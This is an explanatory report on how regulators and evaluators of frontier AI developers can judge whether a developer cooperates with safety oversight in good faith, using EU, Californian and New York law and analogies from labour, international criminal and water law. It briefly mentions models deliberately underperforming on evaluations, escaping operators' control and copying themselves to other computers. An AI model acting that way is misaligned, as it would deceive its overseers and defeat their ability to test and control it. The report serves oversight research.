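# Judging Whether an AI Developer Cooperates with Safety Oversight in Good Faith

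## Who oversees AI developers and what they can observe

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside bodies check how these companies assess and limit severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack, or escaping its operators' control. Some are regulators with legal powers. Others are evaluators, which test models or review a developer's safety claims, usually with the developer's consent. In this report, "overseer" means either kind of body.

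All overseers work at a disadvantage because the developer trains the model, runs most of the tests on it, writes up the results and decides what to hand over. An overseer therefore has to judge the developer as well as the model, and in particular whether the developer is cooperating in good faith. Cooperating in good faith means acting so that the overseer can reach a true judgment, even one that harms the developer's interests.

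### Who can compel an answer

The European Union's AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has the strongest powers. Developers have had duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025, and the Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to METR, a non-profit evaluator that publishes a comparison of frontier AI laws, the strictest EU duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Office may exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it.

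Article 91 of the Act (consolidated text) allows the European Commission to request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must specify the information required, set a deadline and state the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. A developer may reply through its lawyers but remains fully responsible for what they send.

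The Commission may also test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it examine the source code, the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and use every level of access the developer's own employees have. Where the integrity of the test requires it, the Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the examiners try. Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the Office can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

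In practice, the European Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Christoph, writing three months before the powers took effect, called the unit that supervises the riskiest models small and the pool of qualified outside testers even smaller, and cited a recommendation to increase supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. So the Office can in principle look at almost anything, but most of what it knows probably still comes from what developers choose to tell it.

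American states rely instead on publication. *California SB 53* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish some documents and send others to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can sue if they don't. The act itself gives neither office the power to inspect a model or demand documents beyond those it lists. The Attorney General could obtain evidence through the ordinary procedures of a lawsuit, but would need some reason to bring one.

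New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the office may write rules that add further reporting requirements, so how much it can find out depends a good deal on rules it has not yet written. Illinois's SB 315 adds private oversight by requiring every large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor each year and give it all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

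Merken and Scarcella (2026), in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no US federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI. More general laws cover some cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. But a developer that discovers alarming behaviour during testing may have no clear duty to tell the public.

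The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre in the US Commerce Department, examines models by agreement with the companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and private evaluators such as METR also work by agreement. None of them can order a developer to hand over a model. They depend on invitations, so an evaluator that presses a developer too hard may reasonably worry about not being invited back.

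The EU has gone some way towards making those invitations obligatory through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary and details how a developer can meet the AI Act's broad duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show compliance by other adequate means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes the Commission's warning, in its guidelines, that such companies may face more requests. Signatories promise to bring in qualified independent evaluators for a new model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or an early search finds nobody suitable. They also promise those evaluators adequate access, information and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests.

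### How developers test models and report the results

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The tester might give the model a set of security flaws to exploit and count its successes, or compare how well two groups of people do a laboratory task, one with the model's help and one without. The test shows what the model did under the tester's conditions, but the model may be able to do much more under better conditions.

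The effort to close that gap is called elicitation. In the Code, it means technical work to enhance a model's capabilities so that testers can measure the full range that someone could likely attain. Testers write better prompts, give the model tools, allow it more computing time, or train it further on the kind of task in question. They may also use a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes the public model refuse dangerous requests. Without that version, test results can be badly misleading, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens scores zero, just like a model that doesn't know the answer.

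The Code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and to use methods that minimise the risk of the model deliberately underperforming. An outsider looking at a low score still cannot tell whether the model was weak or the developer made too little effort to elicit its capabilities.

Developers usually publish their results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. California's SB 53 requires a "transparency report" on or before release, and a system card qualifies if it contains the required items. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

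SB 53 lets a developer redact information from a report before publishing it when this is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the concern behind it allows, and must keep the full text for five years. The act gives the state no express right to read the full text, so a redaction can hide information from regulators as well as the public. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives model reports unredacted, except where national security law requires otherwise, while the public gets at most a summary.

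### Duties, deadlines and penalties

Each of these regimes relies on the safety framework, a developer's own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In California, a large developer must write one, publish it, review it every year and comply with it. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The developer chooses the framework's wording but can be fined for breaking it.

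Signatories to the EU's Code must give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it, and a full report on each model by the time they put the model on the market. The model report can be up to 15 business days late if the signatory sends an interim version at once and the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The clause includes no test for judging good faith.

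The EU rules on testing address how rigorous evaluations must be, how much elicitation they need, and who should run them. The state laws mostly hold a developer to the assessments its own framework describes. Illinois will check this through an annual audit, but METR reads that audit as purely procedural. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and published what it had to, and the statute does not direct the auditor to judge whether the models are safe.

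Incident reports have the tightest deadlines. The American deadlines are simpler than those in the EU Code, which gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

| Law | In force | Time to report a serious incident | Highest penalty |
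|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
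| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Similar to California's |

Each of these deadlines starts when the developer learns or concludes something, so they are less firm than they look. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the EU's when it becomes aware that its model was involved. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has, which makes it harder to postpone the deadline by putting off a determination. An overseer can easily check the date on a report, but it is much harder to establish when somebody at the company first understood what had happened. The definitions of a reportable incident also leave gaps.

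Fines can be far larger in the EU than in California. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. California's maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just over the state's $500 million revenue line, and negligible for the largest developers. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives misleading answers, withholds access to a model, or breaks the underlying safety rules. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response. California also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

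### What reaches the overseer

Together, these arrangements let an overseer read successive versions of the company's framework, along with system cards, model reports and incident reports. The overseer can compare the date a report arrived with the date the model went on sale. It can also see how the company answers questions and whether its answers are consistent. An evaluator also knows its own terms of access, including how many days it had, which version of the model it was given, whether it could see the model's reasoning, and who had a say over what it published. Anyone can compare a company's public statements, and its lobbying where the record is public, with what the company tells its regulator.

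The overseer does not normally see how the company produced all this. It does not see internal results that nobody wrote up, or tests that the company ran and dropped, perhaps because the test was broken or the result was unwelcome. Nor does it see deliberations, such as a meeting where someone argued for another month of testing and the others gave their reasons for refusing. Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to observe. California requires a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months, but the quality of the summary is limited by the quality of the assessment.

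The EU rules narrow the gap in places. Signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but they need to compile and provide the record only when the AI Office asks for it. Each model report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones. But a regulator requesting information must specify what it wants, and it is unlikely to ask about a discarded test it has never heard of.

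Employees can report problems to overseers. SB 53 protects staff responsible for critical safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. The AI Office runs a secure channel for whistleblowers, which the European Commission lists among its monitoring tools in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Relying on insiders has limits, since an overseer cannot schedule their reports, and their silence may mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody wanted to risk a career.

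How much an overseer can learn from selected test results depends on the developer's motive for selecting them. Suppose a developer runs twelve tests of whether its model helps with biological weapons and reports four, all reassuring. If it chose those four because they were the best designed, the other eight probably add little. If it chose them because they had the lowest scores, the other eight are necessarily worse, and the four offer very little reassurance. The system card could be identical in both cases. The EU Code requires signatories to report all results relevant to understanding the risk, but the developer is the first to decide which results are relevant. An overseer who sees only the four results has to guess whether the other eight resemble them, and that guess depends on why the overseer thinks the developer left them out.

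## What good faith means for a company

A developer cooperates in good faith on some matter if it tries to help the overseer judge that matter accurately, and would keep trying even if the judgment would hurt the developer. The second condition does more to distinguish good faith from bad, because nearly any developer will help an overseer discover that its model is safe.

A developer can meet this definition without handing over everything. It may withhold its source code for fear of theft, provided it tells the overseer what it is withholding and doesn't present the rest as complete.

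Good faith has two senses, and a developer can have one without the other. A developer has subjective good faith if it honestly believes what it tells the overseer and means to inform. It has objective good faith if it deals with the overseer as a fair-minded company with the same information would. A developer might honestly regard an alarming test result as a fluke and leave it out of its report. This developer has subjective good faith but not objective good faith, because a fair-minded company would have mentioned the result and explained its doubts. Conversely, managers who want to hide a result may release it because their lawyers insist, which meets the objective standard but not the subjective one.

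Which sense matters more depends on what the overseer is deciding. Conduct is probably enough if the overseer only wants to know whether this month's evidence is adequate. If it is deciding whether to check next year's reports less closely, it also needs to know about the company's purpose, since the company may have different lawyers by then and its conduct could change.

The objective standard should be higher where only one side knows the facts. People who buy insurance have long owed the insurer "utmost" good faith, which means volunteering every material fact, because usually only they know those facts. AI developers are in much the same position, so it seems reasonable to expect them to volunteer material facts as well as answer questions truthfully.

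### Obeying a rule and defeating its purpose

A developer might promise outside testing for every new model, then release a far more capable system as an "update" under the old model's name and arrange no outside testing for it. If an evaluator asked whether any new models remained untested, the company could truthfully answer no. It would have complied with its promise, at least on its own reading, while evading the evaluator.

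The socio-legal scholar Doreen McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this creative compliance, which means meeting the letter of a law while undermining the policy behind it. One of her examples comes from British accounting in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts, and the law counted a firm as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. A company that wanted to hide debts could set up a firm, take half the shares and give its bank the other half. The parent and the bank each appointed half the directors, so the firm met neither test. But the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so the parent controlled every decision while the debts stayed off its books.

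In 1989, Parliament brought in a much broader definition based on actual control. Companies responded with 50-50 joint ventures in which, they claimed, neither partner had control. Another broad principle required accounts to give "a true and fair view". Some companies put the true and fair version in the notes and left the misleading figures in the accounts themselves, where banks and analysts would use them. A developer could do the same in a system card by reporting a low headline score and mentioning only in a note that the model had refused most of the questions.

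McBarnet concludes that better drafting alone cannot solve the problem, because creative compliance also depends on an attitude that treats law as "a material to be worked on". That attitude often, but not always, goes with bad faith towards an overseer. If the developer above had told the evaluator that it was using the "update" label to avoid testing, and described what the system could do, it would have got around the rule without misleading anyone.

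Companies can also comply symbolically, by setting up policies and offices that look like compliance whether or not they change anything. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how this happened with American employment discrimination law. The law was broad and ambiguous, so managers decided what it meant in practice, and many of the policies they wrote were largely symbolic. Courts then took those policies as a sign of fair treatment without checking whether they worked.

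*When organizations rule* (2011) tested this account on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to company structures over the period. They were most likely to defer when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the ruling concerned unobservable features of an organisation, which AI overseers usually have to judge too. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) found that employers did much better when judges relied on such structures uncritically. Some of that difference may be because the employees in those cases had weaker claims, but Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, also found little evidence that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct.

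AI developers may be especially prone to symbolic compliance, because they write the safety frameworks that regulators then hold them to. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of ethics work inside technology companies, argues that company practice is already shaping what AI policy requires. A company can fall into symbolic compliance without anyone intending to deceive. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models firms as settling into it when visible signals cost less than real risk reduction and enforcement depends on evidence outsiders can verify. The staff of a powerless safety board may sincerely believe in it. An overseer should give a company little credit for having such a board and ask when it last stopped a release.

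### Competence, candour and goodwill

A small developer might test its model for biological risk using the public version, which refuses dangerous questions, and report a low score. It sends the evaluator every transcript, and when the evaluator points out the refusals, it reruns the test with a helpful-only version. The first result was worthless, but the developer acted in good faith throughout. If it had kept using the public version after the evaluator explained the problem, it would have been much harder to blame the mistake on incompetence.

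Regulators seem to find this distinction difficult. The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite (2009), in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance*, describes research on nursing-home inspections that tested a theory by Kagan and Scholz. In their theory, companies break rules because they calculate that it pays, because they disagree on principle, or because they are badly organised, and regulators should respond with penalties, persuasion or advice respectively. The inspectors instead ranked homes on a single scale from bad apples to good apples, and put profit-seekers and incompetents together at the bad end. An overseer of AI developers who did the same could punish a developer that mainly needed advice.

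A developer can also be candid and still fall short of objective good faith if it is careless. For example, a developer might answer every question promptly and never hide an embarrassing fact. When asked whether its model has ever tried to copy itself to another computer, the developer says no, although nobody there has looked at the logs. It believes its answer, but the overseer will rely on that answer, so a developer dealing fairly would either have checked or admitted that it hadn't.

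Good faith doesn't require goodwill towards the overseer either. Braithwaite uses the term "motivational postures" for the attitudes through which people signal how much distance they want from an authority. She found four among nursing-home directors and added a fifth, game playing, from her work on tax. They relate to an AI developer's good faith roughly as follows.

| Posture | Attitude to the regulator | Bearing on good faith |
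|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Shares its goals and builds them into management | Usually favourable, though a committed company can be careless |
| Capitulation | Does as it asks, mainly to avoid trouble | Uncertain: the company may answer questions and volunteer nothing |
| Resistance | Sees it as unfair and opposes it | Compatible, if the information still arrives |
| Disengagement | Has stopped caring what it thinks | Poor, since the company makes little effort to inform |
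| Game playing | Studies its rules in order to get round them | Poor: close to strategic cooperation, which aims to influence the overseer's conclusion rather than inform it |

Resistant nursing home directors disputed their inspection results and questioned the inspectors' competence, but they were no more likely than others to reject the goal of good care. Their homes' compliance tended to improve when the directors found the inspectors cooperative and the inspectors saw no need to intervene. Disengaged homes got worse whatever the inspectors did. These are correlations, and a nursing home's managers are very different from an AI company with a large legal department, but the findings suggest that hostility and dishonesty are separate things.

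Braithwaite and her colleagues gave up looking for "true" motives in these encounters. They observed a mixture of motive, strategy and reaction to criticism. The tone of a developer's letters is probably a similar mixture, and an overseer shouldn't infer too much from it.

### Cooperation that pays

Suppose a developer gives evaluators generous access only because banks won't buy its models without outside testing, and nobody in management cares about the truth for its own sake. Is this good faith?

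The argument against treating self-interested cooperation as good faith is that the company will stop cooperating as soon as it no longer benefits. The argument for doing so is that companies exist partly to make money, so if self-interest ruled out good faith, hardly any company could show it, and the concept would be useless to an overseer.

The reason for adopting a practice can differ from the aim of each act within it. A surgeon may have gone into medicine for the money and still be trying to cure the patient. Similarly, a company can adopt a rule of full disclosure because disclosure is good for business, and still be trying to inform people when it follows the rule.

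A company's disclosures become unreliable if it recalculates each time whether to disclose. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so a developer that put the chance of detection at one in ten would expect concealment to cost it at most $100,000, and delaying a major launch could easily cost more. A developer that decides case by case will therefore conceal a result that it would have disclosed under a settled rule, even one adopted for profit.

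Managers who adopted a rule for profit can also drop it for profit, perhaps when a bad result threatens a product worth billions, so good faith can be more or less robust. An overseer may reasonably conclude that a developer has acted in good faith at the stakes it has faced so far, and leave open what it would do at higher ones. It also matters whether a company that drops the rule tells the overseer that it will no longer share such results. The overseer loses information either way, but if it isn't told, it will go on trusting reports that are no longer reliable.

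### Whose mind counts

A large developer has thousands of employees who want and know different things. There is still a case that the company itself can intend to mislead.

1. A company has procedures, such as board votes and release approvals, that turn many people's views into one decision.
2. That decision depends on the procedure as well as on what the individuals believe.
3. The company pursues goals through such decisions. It gathers information, changes course when a plan fails, and rewards staff who advance the goal.
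4. This kind of pattern is most of what anyone relies on when attributing an intention to a person.
5. So if a company's decisions, knowledge and rewards make best sense as an attempt to mislead an overseer, the company intends to mislead, even if no employee would put it that way.

The second premise is the least obvious. Suppose three executives must decide whether to send an evaluator a late test result. Company policy is to send it if the test was sound and the result is relevant to risk.

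| | Was the test sound? | Is the result relevant? | Send it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Head of product | Yes | No | No |
| General counsel | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company withholds the result if they vote on whether to send it, but sends it if they vote on the two underlying questions and apply the policy. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The same people with the same beliefs reach opposite decisions, so the choice of procedure is part of what makes the decision the company's own.

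The fourth premise is easier to dispute, because a company has no experiences and some philosophers think intention requires them. But an overseer mainly wants to predict what the company will do and hold it responsible, and the pattern is enough for both.

Knowledge is harder to attribute. An engineer may know that a test broke halfway through while a writer in another department describes it as complete, and neither is lying. If a company knew everything that any employee knew, every large company would constantly be making statements it knew to be false. It seems fairer to say that the company knew the report was false if the information reached someone whose job was to correct it, or if managers had arranged things so that it wouldn't. Rewards are also evidence of a company's goals. If bonuses depend on launch dates, and a manager who held out for more testing lost a promotion, that is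 probably better evidence than the company's framework. Still, bonus schemes often encourage behaviour that nobody wanted.

The main objection is that a company's units may disagree. Suppose the safety team promises an evaluator full access, and a week later the legal team cuts it off. Both departments were doing their jobs as they saw them and nobody planned the outcome, but to the evaluator it looks like a plan to win credit for openness and then withhold the evidence.

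Early in a dispute, that explanation is often right. But companies have people who can settle disagreements between departments. Once the evaluator has told the chief executive that the lawyers have cut off its access, and the chief executive knowingly does nothing to restore it, the company has made a decision. The objection is also much weaker against a finding about conduct. A company is responsible for reconciling what its departments promise, so an overseer can conclude that the company dealt with it unfairly without concluding that anyone meant to.

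The hardest case is a company that deliberately keeps each department from knowing what the others are doing so that nobody has to lie. From outside, this looks just like ordinary disorganisation, and an overseer would probably need an insider or internal documents to tell the difference.

### Contesting a rule in court

Consider a developer that sues to overturn a rule letting a regulator's examiners test its model with logging switched off. It argues publicly that the rule puts the model's weights at risk of theft. While the case is pending, it admits the examiners on the rule's terms.

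This developer is acting in good faith. The regulator gets the evidence it needs and knows what the company objects to. The company resembles what Kagan and Scholz call a "political citizen", but it is more law-abiding than most, since their political citizens break the rules they dispute. This developer also acts in better faith than a company that quietly follows its own convenient reading of the rule, because it lets a judge decide who is right.

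Good faith is harder to judge if the court suspends the rule and the developer lawfully shuts the examiners out, because the regulator then has less information. Much depends on whether the company preserves the evidence, explains what it is withholding and offers another way of checking the model. A company can also use litigation as a tactic. McBarnet found that regulators with broad powers were wary of using them in court, partly because one defeat could weaken the rule in every later case. A developer that threatened to sue over every request might therefore wear a regulator down without winning in court. It helps to check whether the company tells the court and the regulator the same things about its model.

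### Resisting an overseer that may be partial

A developer may also believe that the overseer is not looking for the truth. Recent events at the US government's testing centre make this worry more than hypothetical. The centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to two former government officials quoted anonymously in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

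Critics feared that politics would influence the centre's decisions, and that the centre might alter or tone down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring prominence and perhaps money to the centre, which had a budget of $10 million a year. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that the president would ensure the US continued to lead in the technology.

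Other reports are consistent with this. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a news report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

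A developer can resist the centre in good faith, though none of these reports describes one doing so. Suppose a developer refused to cooperate because it believed that officials would use its test results to punish it for its politics. Refusing would break no law, because the centre works by agreement. And if an overseer will decide on political grounds whatever the evidence, withholding evidence from it doesn't prevent a true judgment.

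But the belief is convenient, since any developer with bad results has a motive to find its overseer biased. A developer that is merely sincere has only subjective good faith. To meet the objective standard, it would need grounds that a fair-minded company would accept. The November report gives grounds for thinking that the White House could influence the centre's findings, but doesn't show that it has. That seems enough to justify asking for safeguards, such as written terms on who may see the results, but not refusing all access.

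The developer would also have to resist openly. If it gave the centre a weakened version of its model while claiming to cooperate fully, it would mislead everyone who relies on the centre's findings, even if its suspicions were correct. It should give the evidence it withholds from the centre to another competent body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, on terms that allow an unfavourable conclusion.

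Finally, the developer should be as concerned about partiality in its favour as about partiality against it. Some of the centre's critics fear that it will be too lenient towards the industry. A developer cares more about a favourable verdict than a true one if it welcomes White House influence when it expects leniency but objects when it expects a harsh verdict. If a developer acting in good faith had a bad result and expected the centre to suppress it, the developer would publish the result itself or take it to an overseer that would act on it.

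## How law infers willingness from conduct

Courts and regulators often have to decide whether an organisation is really trying to do something or only appearing to. They can seldom see its internal deliberations, so they have developed tests that start from its conduct. Labour boards judge whether an employer wants an agreement with its workers' union, and the International Criminal Court judges whether a state wants to prosecute one of its own officials. Tribunals judge whether neighbouring states negotiate seriously, enforcement agencies judge whether a company deserves credit for helping an investigation, and civil courts judge why evidence disappeared. Most of these tests mix the subjective and objective senses of good faith, because they involve inferring a party's purpose by comparing its conduct with what a reasonable party would have done.

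### Bargaining with a union

In the US, Section 8(d) of the National Labor Relations Act requires employers and unions to "meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith" about pay, hours and working conditions, but it does not require either side to accept a proposal or make a concession. An employer may therefore refuse everything the union wants, which lawyers call hard bargaining. But it breaks the law if it attends meetings while working to prevent any agreement, which they call surface bargaining.

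From outside, the two can look much the same. The National Labor Relations Board's *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), a ruling by the federal agency that enforces the Act, gathers seven signs of bad faith from earlier cases:

1. delaying tactics
2. unreasonable demands
3. changing terms unilaterally when the law requires bargaining over them
4. trying to bypass the union
5. failing to appoint a negotiator with enough authority
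6. withdrawing from points already agreed
7. scheduling meetings arbitrarily

The Board has to weigh an employer's whole conduct, so the list guides the decision without settling it.

Nobody disputed the facts of the case. In May 1983 a union representing the hotel's electricians, plumbers, carpenters and similar staff proposed a new contract. The hotel rejected all the proposals and asked at meeting after meeting to extend the old contract for a year without changes. Its only wage offer, made in October, was a raise of 20 cents an hour, starting a year after the old contract had expired. When the union's negotiator said he could see no change in the hotel's position, the hotel's spokesman replied, "Well, that fulfills our obligation."

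The administrative law judge found that the hotel did not seriously intend to reach agreement. The Board reversed that finding and dismissed the complaint. It found none of the seven signs and counted several things in the hotel's favour, including its attendance at 13 sessions, its wage offer, an agreement in principle on sick leave and a history of successful bargaining. In the Board's view, an employer may stand firm if it reasonably believes that its position is fair or that it is strong enough to make the other side accept. A stricter rule would force employers to improve on every expired contract.

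The Board's General Counsel, who prosecutes these cases, has to prove bad faith but had not put the union's written proposals in evidence, so the Board drew no conclusion about whether they were reasonable. The spokesman's remark could be an admission that the hotel was bargaining without intending to reach an agreement, or it could equally be the impatience of a negotiator in the stronger position. The Board gave the remark no weight in its reasons.

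Employers sometimes lose cases because of this kind of firmness. Proskauer's *Hard Bargaining Gone Bad* (2025), a law firm's commentary, reports that a federal appeals court upheld a finding of surface bargaining against George Washington University Hospital in June 2025. The finding rested largely on three core proposals that the hospital made between 2016 and 2018. In 2021 a divided Board had ruled for the hospital, overruling the judge who first heard the case, but in 2024 the Board found against the hospital.

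Employers also have to support some of their claims. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a union asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour, and the company answered that anything above 2.5 cents would put it out of business. The union asked to send an accountant to look at the books, and then asked for any records that would back up the claim. The company refused both requests and said the union had no legal right to the information.

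The Court upheld the Board's finding of bad faith. It reasoned that honest bargaining requires honest claims, and that an argument worth making in a negotiation is "important enough to require some sort of proof of its accuracy". The Board had asked only for reasonable proof in a form that would not delay the bargaining, so the employer did not have to disclose all its financial records.

The Court added that a refusal would not always amount to bad faith. Justice Frankfurter, joined by two colleagues, thought the National Labor Relations Board had nonetheless treated one fact as decisive. He wrote that good faith must normally be inferred from "more or less persuasive manifestations of another's state of mind". He thought the evidence should include the parties' earlier relations and the events that explain how they behaved during bargaining. Later practice has been less cautious than either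 opinion. In 1984 the Board noted that courts widely treated the duty to provide proof as automatic. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit (2006) overturned the Board's ruling for a company that had clearly claimed it could not pay and then withheld its financial documents.

An employer can still escape the duty by choosing its words carefully. The hotel's spokesman in Atlanta talked for 45 minutes about the poor state of the economy and the concessions that unions elsewhere were making. He later said it was "not necessarily true" that the hotel was making money. The Board decided he had conveyed that the hotel was unwilling, rather than unable, to pay, so the hotel owed the union no proof. This makes some sense, because an employer that says only that it doesn't want to pay has made no factual claim to check. But it rewards negotiators who imply that the employer can't afford to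 pay without saying so.

### A state that may be shielding a suspect

The International Criminal Court is meant to act only when national courts do not. Under Article 17 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, it must turn a case away if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. Article 17(2) describes three situations that can show unwillingness:

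1. The state is conducting the proceedings in order to shield the suspect from criminal responsibility.
2. The proceedings have suffered an unjustified delay which, in the circumstances, is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice.
3. The proceedings lack independence or impartiality, and the state is conducting them in a way that is inconsistent with that intent.

Besides delay or a lack of independence, the judges must therefore also find that the conduct is inconsistent with a real wish to prosecute.

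The court applied these rules in two Libyan cases after the 2011 revolution. It wanted to try Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of the deposed ruler, and Abdullah Al-Senussi, the ruler's intelligence chief, for crimes against civilians during the uprising, but Libya wanted to try both men itself.

Libya lost the first case because the judges found it unable to prosecute. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2013) found that a militia in the town of Zintan was holding Gaddafi and that the government could not obtain custody of him. It also could not protect witnesses properly, and attempts to find Gaddafi a lawyer had failed. The judges had no doubt that the government was making every effort to obtain him, but having found it unable to prosecute, they did not consider whether it was willing.

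They did reach that question with Al-Senussi, whom the government held in a Tripoli prison. His lawyers argued that Libya had investigated for two years without finding enough evidence for a single charge, and that investigators had questioned him without a lawyer present. The International Criminal Court (2013) looked at the dates. The investigation opened in April 2012, Mauritania handed him over that September, and the case reached the Libyan chamber that decides on charges in September 2013. That was less than 18 months, for alleged crimes committed across the country over many years. The dates of the witness interviews showed that investigators had kept working throughout.

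The judges held that they should measure delay against the circumstances of the particular investigation, not against an abstract ideal of justice. They found no unjustified delay by that measure. They attributed the lack of a lawyer mainly to the security situation in Libya. In October 2013 they ruled that Libya was neither unwilling nor unable, and left the case to its courts.

Libya carried the burden of proof because it was asking the court to step aside. But anyone who made factual allegations against Libya had to substantiate them, according to the official summary enclosed with Ban's *Letter dated 19 March 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014). The summary adds that debating willingness is meaningful only when there are doubts about whether the proceedings are genuine. So in practice, Al-Senussi's lawyers had to raise a real doubt before Libya had to dispel it.

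Appeal judges at the International Criminal Court confirmed the outcome in both cases in 2014. They explained that a state is "unwilling" mainly when its proceedings would let a suspect evade justice. An unfair trial is not by itself evidence of unwillingness, although the judges allowed an exception for proceedings so unfair that nobody could call them a genuine form of justice. Some human rights groups objected, and Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society* records members' worries about whether Libya could hold fair proceedings. In July 2015 a Tripoli court sentenced Al-Senussi to death. The judges had evidently been right that Libya was not shielding him, but their test was never meant to measure fairness in general. How informative a finding of willingness is depends on what was tested, and a state can be willing to prosecute a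 suspect without being willing to try him fairly.

### Negotiations between states

Water from Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, used to flow down the river Carol into Spain, where farmers needed it for irrigation. France planned to generate electricity by diverting the water, and to return an equal amount from another river before the border. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty and its additional act required France to get Spain's agreement first.

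The arbitral tribunal in *Lake Lanoux* (1957) rejected that argument because it would have given Spain a veto over works on French territory. But it held that France had to consult Spain genuinely and give Spanish interests a reasonable place in its plans. A state could break such a duty by ending talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, disregarding agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

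Spain also feared that France would gain the physical power to cut off the water. The tribunal answered that the law does not presume bad faith, and noted that nobody had previously accused either country of knowingly breaking the rules on water. To decide whether France had taken Spain seriously, it traced how the French offer changed. France first proposed to compensate Spain without returning any water. It later offered to return part of the water and, in 1954, all of it. In 1955 it added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres, and in 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish farmers and to keep a reserve for very dry years. The Spanish delegation replied that any diversion was unacceptable, so there was no point in discussing amounts.

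France won even though it never gave up the diversion. Its real concessions on the terms evidently satisfied the tribunal.

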